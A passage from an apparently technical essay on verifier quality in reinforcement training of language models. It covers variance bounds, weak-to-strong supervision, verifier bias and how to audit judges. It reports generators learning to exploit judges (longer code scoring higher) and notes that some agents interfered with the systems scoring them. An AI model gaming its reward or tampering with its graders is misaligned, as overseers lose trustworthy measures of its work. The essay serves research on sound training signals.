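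A deeper problem is that the independence assumption makes the expected update zero. If the scores are independent of s, the average of their product is the product of their averages, and both averages are zero. The proposition therefore describes a verifier that provides no training signal, and its bound measures how fast pure noise shrinks as the group grows.

In the toy case with a perfect verifier and p = 0.2, the normalised scores are 2 for the correct program and −0.5 for the wrong one. The average update is 0.2 × 2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.5) × (−0.2) = 0.4. The average squared length of the update for a group of G is then

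0.16 + 0.36/G

The 0.16 is the square of the useful signal, and it doesn't shrink as the group size G grows. With eight programs the total is 0.205, about ten times the proof's bound of 0.02. The other term, 0.36/G, does shrink, and it comes entirely from sampling programs. Chojecki still labels the whole quantity verification variance.

Noise also falls as 1/G without any normalisation, because the update averages more outputs. Subtracting the average score as a baseline can reduce the noise further. Dividing by a fixed standard deviation scales the signal and the noise on a task by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

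## Can a weaker system check a more capable one?

The variance inequality has terms for noise, curvature, step size and the alignment coefficient ρ, but none for the verifier's capability. A verifier that could never produce a good output itself can satisfy the inequality, as long as its scores separate the generator's good outputs from its bad ones. For example, a few lines of code that can't solve a sudoku can still check a completed grid without error.

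*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) makes a similar point with a simple model of selection. A generator proposes actions, and a verifier judges each one correctly with the same probability whether the action is good or bad. Selection improves on the generator whenever that probability exceeds 50%. If 20% of proposed actions are good and the verifier is right 90% of the time, 69% of the actions it accepts are good.

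A weaker verifier is likely to violate the assumption of equal accuracy on every action, because it tends to consistently miss faults that are beyond its ability to detect. A weak verifier can satisfy the inequality in principle, but experiments are needed to show how often its weakness causes bias.

### How much the verifier's strength matters

Song and colleagues varied the generator and the verifier separately, using the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families of open language models. The generator wrote 128 answers per question, and the verifier scored each answer once. They measured the gain from filtering as the accuracy of the answers the verifier kept minus the accuracy of all the answers.

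The gain rose with the computing power used to pretrain the verifier when the generator was held fixed. It fell as the generator became stronger and the verifier stayed the same, which Song and colleagues attribute to errors that are harder to detect. They found that a gain "cannot always be assured" when a smaller model checks a larger one.

A better generator has less room to improve, which could explain part of the fall. The table shows this effect for the unreliable test machine, which accepts 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones at every pass rate.

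| Generator's pass rate | Accepted programs that are correct | Gain | Gain as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 50 points | 67% |
| 50% | 90% | 40 points | 80% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 8.8 points | 88% |

The gain falls by more than 80% even though the verifier is as accurate as before. The relative measure in the last column avoids this problem. Song and colleagues use a similar measure for models that check themselves, but they report absolute gains when one model checks another. Those results can't show whether a smaller gain comes from subtler errors or from less room for improvement.

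Some of their other results show more clearly that a checker needs some minimum ability. They had models solve and check 288 small sudoku puzzles. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 points. Versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing. Checking a grid is easy for a program, but a language model has to reason through the rows, columns and boxes. On trivia questions, even the largest model gained less than one point, probably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't recognise the right answer either.

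These experiments date from 2024. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives a newer comparison on a harder task, writing a complete code repository from a description. Several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, attempted 104 such tasks. Four other models, which could inspect and run the code, scored the attempts. The Qwen Team compared these scores with the results of each repository's original tests, using up to four attempts per task.

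| Evaluator | Picked the best attempt | Kendall's τ | Average test score of attempts rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.579 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.553 | 0.595 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.493 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.420 | 0.611 |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs the evaluator ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. The newer Qwen model ranked attempts better than the older one, as Song and colleagues' results would predict. The Qwen Team also concludes from the last column that good ranking doesn't guarantee good filtering. But each figure in that column averages only 118 to 139 attempts. If individual test scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, each average has a standard error of about 0.026, which is larger than any difference in the column.

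The test was also easier than scoring during training. The researchers chose attempts whose test scores differed as much as possible, whereas a generator in training may produce several attempts of nearly equal quality.

How well a model checks work depends on the procedure as well as on the model. The same evaluator became more accurate when its instructions required end-to-end tests, stopped it from repairing the code it was scoring, and told it to read less of the repository. For one Qwen model, τ rose from 0.379 to 0.473. A further version of the instructions, with longer lists of rules, made most measures worse.

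Filtering by such an evaluator had a modest effect on training. The team fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on 9,139 solutions that the evaluator had rated 8 or higher, and the model's score rose from 11.4 to 23.5. The same number of randomly chosen solutions raised it to 21.6, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the evaluator. Training on all 19,050 solutions raised it to 24.8 but took longer.

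### A capable verifier that fails on a new task

A verifier can also be much stronger than the generator and still give poor training signals. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, trained models that answer questions about images. In the main example, the generator was Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and the verifier was Google's far larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The generator wrote four answers per question, and the verifier scored them without seeing the answer key. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the generator to make the highest-scoring answer more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. Lin applied this method to MathVista, a set of math questions with images, and to MMMU, which covers 30 university subjects.

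| Questions | MathVista, before | MathVista, after | MMMU, before | MMMU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 65.4% | 75.0% | 49.5% | 53.3% |
| New | 65.0% | 73.0% | 51.4% | 50.6% |

On MMMU, across six combinations of three generators and two verifiers, accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points on the training questions but fell by an average of 1.4 points on new ones. An engineer who tracked only the training questions would have thought the whole process was working.

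The 1.4-point loss on new questions is small for a 200-question test. It amounts to about three answers, and all six combinations used the same questions. The contrast with MathVista's 8-point gain is more convincing, but the verifier's mistakes explain only part of the difference, because training on correct labels raised accuracy on new MMMU questions by 0.8 points.

Lin separates these two causes by comparing directions in parameter space. Gradient fidelity is the cosine of the angle between the verifier's update and the update that correct labels would give on the same questions. Gradient transferability is the cosine of the angle between the correct update for the training questions and the correct update for new ones. If the two angles add up to less than 90°, the verifier's update must point at least partly in the right direction for new questions.

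On MathVista the angles were 41° and 39°, which satisfies the condition. On MMMU, with a different generator and verifier, they were 68° and 72°, so the condition guarantees nothing there. The directly measured cosine between the verifier's update and the correct update for new questions was −0.13. If capability means performance on new questions, this corresponds to a negative ρ, even though the verifier's update was partly right for the training questions.

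The correspondence is loose because Lin measured gradients of the DPO objective, not of accuracy. In that same combination, the correct update at the start of training had a cosine of +0.31 with the correct update for new questions, but training on correct labels still lowered accuracy on new questions from 53.3% to 51.3%.

Lin's remedy keeps a pair only if the verifier gives the preferred answer a score of at least 0.9. This turned the average loss of 1.4 points on new MMMU questions into a gain of 1.0. Lin attributes the improvement to the removal of wrong labels, but a comparison for Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests another explanation. The figures are accuracy on new questions, averaged over three runs:

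| Labels used | All pairs | Questions kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's | 50.5% | 54.0% |
| Correct | 51.2% | 54.8% |

Correcting the labels adds less than one point in either column, while filtering adds about 3.5 points in either row. The filter seems to have helped here mainly by selecting better training questions.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

The strongest evidence that a weak system can guide a stronger one comes from a different kind of training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), fine-tuned strong models on labels produced by weaker ones. They compared each strong "student" with its weak supervisor and with the same student trained on correct labels:

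share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student with correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the student with correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 recovered about half on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised it, and nearly 80% when the researchers added a term that rewarded confidence in its own predictions. Reward modelling, which means predicting the answers people prefer, is the closest of the three tasks to building a verifier, but ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap on it.

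A student can outperform its supervisor if it doesn't copy all of the supervisor's errors. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) explain how in *Discrepancies are Virtue*. In their model, the supervisor and the student each predict a number from a weighted sum of features, and fitting the student means choosing its weights. The student learns a pattern in the supervisor's errors, along with the correct answers, if its features can reproduce that pattern. Otherwise, the errors look like random noise and largely average out over many examples.

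They assume that both sets of features can represent the correct answer almost exactly, so bias is small and most of the supervisor's error is variance from its own limited training data. Let the supervisor use d_w feature dimensions and the student d_s, with d_c in common, and let the student train on N examples. The share of the supervisor's variance that reaches the student is then approximately

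(d_c + (d_w − d_c) · d_s/N) / d_w

Suppose the supervisor has 100 dimensions, the student has 50, and the student trains on 1,000 examples. The student inherits 24% of the variance if they share 20 dimensions and 48% if they share 45. More examples reduce only the part outside the shared dimensions.

A similar calculation works for a systematic error. With unlimited examples, least-squares fitting projects the supervisor's labels onto the set of functions that the student can represent. If the correct function is in that set, Pythagoras's theorem gives

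supervisor's error = student's error + disagreement between them

where each term is an average squared difference. A supervisor with an error of 0.25 that disagrees with its student by 0.10 produces a student with an error of 0.15. If the student can represent the supervisor's labels exactly, the disagreement is zero and the student inherits every error. Goel and colleagues, who measured how similarly language models err, likewise found that complementary knowledge between supervisor and student was important for these gains.

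The theory does not show that capability protects a student from bad supervision. A more capable student may be able to represent more of the supervisor's errors. For example, a strong model could easily learn a simple rule like "accept programs that crash on an empty input".

Reinforcement learning adds a problem that these experiments leave out. Burns and colleagues' student models learned from a fixed set of examples, so an error affecting 1% of the labels continued to affect 1%. In the generator-verifier loop, the generator produces the outputs that the verifier scores. If the verifier overrates some kind of output, training makes that kind more common, and the errors no longer average out.

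*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) claims, contrary to the weak-to-strong results, that a model "cannot climb above the discrimination ability of its judge". Discrimination means telling good outputs from bad ones, which doesn't require the ability to produce good ones. The paper's own simulation also shows no ceiling for normally distributed errors. In a choice among 4,096 outputs, a judge whose scores correlated at 0.5 with the true scores achieved half the gain of a perfect judge, and the theoretical gain keeps growing with more outputs.

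The claim that a weaker system cannot check a more capable one is more plausible when the generator trains against a judge with exploitable errors. The paper lists proof checkers, program execution and game rules as the only current verifiers that withstand such training.

### How a generator outgrows a fixed verifier

The Qwen Team goes further and argues that no fixed reward function can remain effective as the generator improves. Training exploits the differences between what a verifier measures and what people want, as in the experiments where training reached a plateau or collapsed. The team adds that even without exploitation, an evaluator tuned on weak outputs may be unable to tell good outputs from excellent ones.

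The same can happen with pass/fail verdicts. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct programs, 5% of programs with obvious faults and 90% of programs with subtle faults. The table shows its false-positive rate (FPR) and Youden's index (J) for two generators.

| Generator | Correct | Obvious faults | Subtle faults | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40% | 50% | 10% | 19% | 0.76 |
| Stronger | 80% | 2% | 18% | 82% | 0.14 |

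The stronger generator's few remaining errors are the kind that the verifier misses. This can happen with an unchanged verifier, even if the generator never trained against it. An engineer who measured J on the weaker generator and then switched to a newer model would greatly overestimate the quality of the verdicts.

When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, some judges saw only the code and screenshots, and the models learned to exploit these judges by writing longer code, which scored higher. Another judge operated each page in a browser and scored what happened. Training with this judge kept code length stable and gave better results on test tasks. In 2026, some agents also interfered with the systems that scored them, so training can change the verifier itself.

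Some fixed reward functions stay accurate however capable the generator becomes, so "no fixed reward function" is too strong as a general rule. The rules of Go identify the winner correctly however well the players play, and a sudoku checker works on a grid from any source. The argument applies to verifiers that only approximate the goal. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide every interesting property of every other program. But that limit applies to programs by weak generators too, so it doesn't explain why a verifier would become less useful over time.

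Wu and Raghunathan's solution is to improve the verifier along with the generator. Updating the verifier isn't enough if the update adds no new information. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models themselves had accepted, so each round had a new generator and a new verifier. The gain from filtering dropped almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Wu and Raghunathan added new information by training their verifier with reference solutions. They leave open whether the method works for other skills where a reference makes an output easier to check.

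### Estimating noise, alignment and bias

Engineers can estimate the terms of the variance inequality at any point in training by keeping the generator's parameters fixed, computing updates from several batches without applying them, and comparing the results. Some of the batches need trusted scores from experts, answer keys or a much more thorough checker.

Let b be the part of the average update at right angles to the true gradient, g*. The table shows the average result of each comparison. The last column gives values for the running example, where the squared gradient is 1, ρ = 0.8, both noise variances are 5 and the bias has length 0.3.

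| Updates compared | Calculation | Average result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outputs, scored twice by the verifier | squared length of the difference | 2σ_V² | 10 |
| Different outputs, each scored by the verifier | squared length of the difference | 2(σ_G² + σ_V²) | 20 |
| Different outputs, each scored by the verifier | dot product | ρ²‖g*‖² + ‖b‖² | 0.73 |
| Different outputs, one batch scored by the verifier and one with trusted labels | dot product | ρ‖g*‖² | 0.80 |
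| Different outputs, both with trusted labels | dot product | ‖g*‖² | 1.00 |

The first row gives the verification noise, σ_V². Half the second row minus σ_V² gives the generation noise, σ_G². Dividing the fourth row by the fifth, which is the projection formula in Chojecki's Proposition 4.5, gives ρ = 0.8. Subtracting ρ²‖g*‖² = 0.64 from the third row leaves 0.09, the squared length of the bias.

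The dot products need separately sampled outputs. If both updates used the same outputs, they would share generation noise, and this noise would count as agreement.

The number of batches needed depends on how the noise is distributed. If the noise is spread evenly over 10,000 directions, a single dot product in the third row has a standard deviation of about 0.11. Confining the noise to 100 directions raises that to about 1.1, so the same precision requires 100 times as many measurements.

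Working with scores takes less compute than working with gradients. Scoring a few hundred outputs several times each shows how much the verdicts vary, but a faulty test suite can give the same wrong verdicts every time. Comparing the verdicts with trusted labels then gives the rates at which the verifier accepts correct and wrong outputs. If it accepts none of 300 independently sampled wrong outputs, the 95% upper limit for its false-positive rate is about 1%.

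Both error rates matter because verifiers can fail in opposite ways. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that builds verifiers automatically and examines tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The automatically built verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the benchmark's official verifiers more often accepted wrong ones. Missing verdicts also matter. In one comparison, the verifiers with the best judgement ranked near the bottom overall because they gave no verdict on a third of the solutions.

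Averages over many outputs can hide poor judgement of individual ones. The Qwen Team had judges score web pages made by eight models. The judges' rankings of the models correlated with human rankings at 0.81 to 0.91, but the judges agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. If a tie counts as a third possible result, that may be little better than chance. Training uses the individual scores, so ranking models well is weak evidence that a judge is suitable for training.

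Chojecki's κ is a gradient-free test of the whole loop, estimated from battery scores before and after training on a fixed budget. It shows whether the system improved, but not which part of the loop was responsible.

Detecting a small change in score requires a large test set. If the score rises from 0.40 to 0.46 on two independent sets of 500 pass/fail tasks, the 95% margin of error on the gain is about 6 points either way, so the interval just includes zero. With 5,000 tasks per set, the margin is about 2 points. Using the same tasks before and after usually narrows the interval, provided that the system doesn't train on them. Lin's MMMU results show how misleading scores on the training questions can be.

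### When nobody can label the hardest outputs

Estimating ρ requires trusted labels, unlike estimating σ_V² and σ_G². As a generator becomes more capable than the people and programs that supply those labels, ρ becomes impossible to measure on some of its outputs.

If the verifier's errors are random within each task and the gradients of different tasks are at right angles, then ρ is the average of the tasks' J values, weighted by the squared length of each task's gradient. The engineers measure a J of 0.8 on the tasks they can label, but J could be anything from −1 to 1 on the rest.

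| Share of the squared gradient from unlabelled tasks | Lowest possible ρ | Highest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| 60% | −0.28 | 0.92 |

In the last row, the engineers can't tell whether training helps or harms. Training tends to move a system toward this case because tasks that the generator nearly always solves contribute little to the gradient, so the weight shifts to harder tasks as soon as the generator begins to solve some of them.

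The experiments described here avoid this problem by using tasks with known answers, which open research problems don't have. Song and colleagues had answer keys for their mathematics questions, and the Qwen Team had the original tests for each repository.

A low pass rate is also hard to interpret without trusted labels, because a task can look difficult only because its verifier is bad. When the Qwen Team reviewed a set of programming tasks, unclear instructions or unsuitable tests were much more common among the tasks its model never solved.

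Engineers can plant faults in correct outputs and count how many the verifier catches, but a strong generator's own faults may be subtler than the planted ones. They can also measure J on tasks of increasing difficulty and extrapolate the trend, which works only if harder tasks don't introduce new kinds of error. Neither method can rule out a negative ρ on outputs that nobody can judge.

### Which problem to fix first

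As a rough rule, the inequality implies that removing errors that oppose the true gradient takes priority over reducing verification noise. In the running example, removing enough of these errors to raise ρ from 0.4 to 0.8, with the noise unchanged, multiplies the best guaranteed gain by 3.8. Halving the noise at ρ = 0.8 multiplies it by only 1.3. If ρ is negative, reducing the noise moves the generator more steadily in the wrong direction.

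Engineers should therefore start with bias the generator can exploit. The most useful outputs to inspect are wrong ones that the verifier accepts, especially if they share a feature the generator could easily produce more often. For the faulty test suite, the remedy is to add the missing test with an empty input.

The next priority is to base verdicts on something outside the models, such as running the program or checking a proof. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) used a formal program verifier, which decides whether code meets a written specification. On new problems from DafnyBench, a benchmark of verified programs, training raised the model's success rate from 66.1% to 93.5%. The reward also included an integrity audit that could overrule the program verifier. This precaution makes sense because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which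 may be wrong or incomplete.

If no external check covers the whole task, engineers can combine verifiers that make different mistakes. Suppose official tests accept 98% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, while generated tests accept 70% and 5%. If their errors are independent and a program must pass both, together they accept 69% of correct programs and 1% of wrong ones. The combination is much better for selection because the ratio of these rates is about 69, compared with 5 for the official tests and 14 for the generated ones.

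For training with random errors, however, adding the generated tests to the official ones lowers J from 0.78 to 0.68. It is still worthwhile if the official tests have an exploitable fault that the generated tests catch. Two judges that work from different evidence are more likely to provide this protection than two similar language models, whose errors are often correlated.

A verifier that passes these checks still needs new audits on the current generator's outputs, at intervals that match the speed of training. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, near-misses took over within about 50 steps, so an audit every 500 steps would have come much too late. Repeated audits also help catch faults that start out rare. A sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 outputs, and training may soon make that fault common.

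Smaller steps come last because they don't help against bias, though they are easy to try first. If true performance on new tasks keeps falling even with very small steps, noise is an unlikely cause, and the verifier's bias and the choice of training tasks are the next things to examine.
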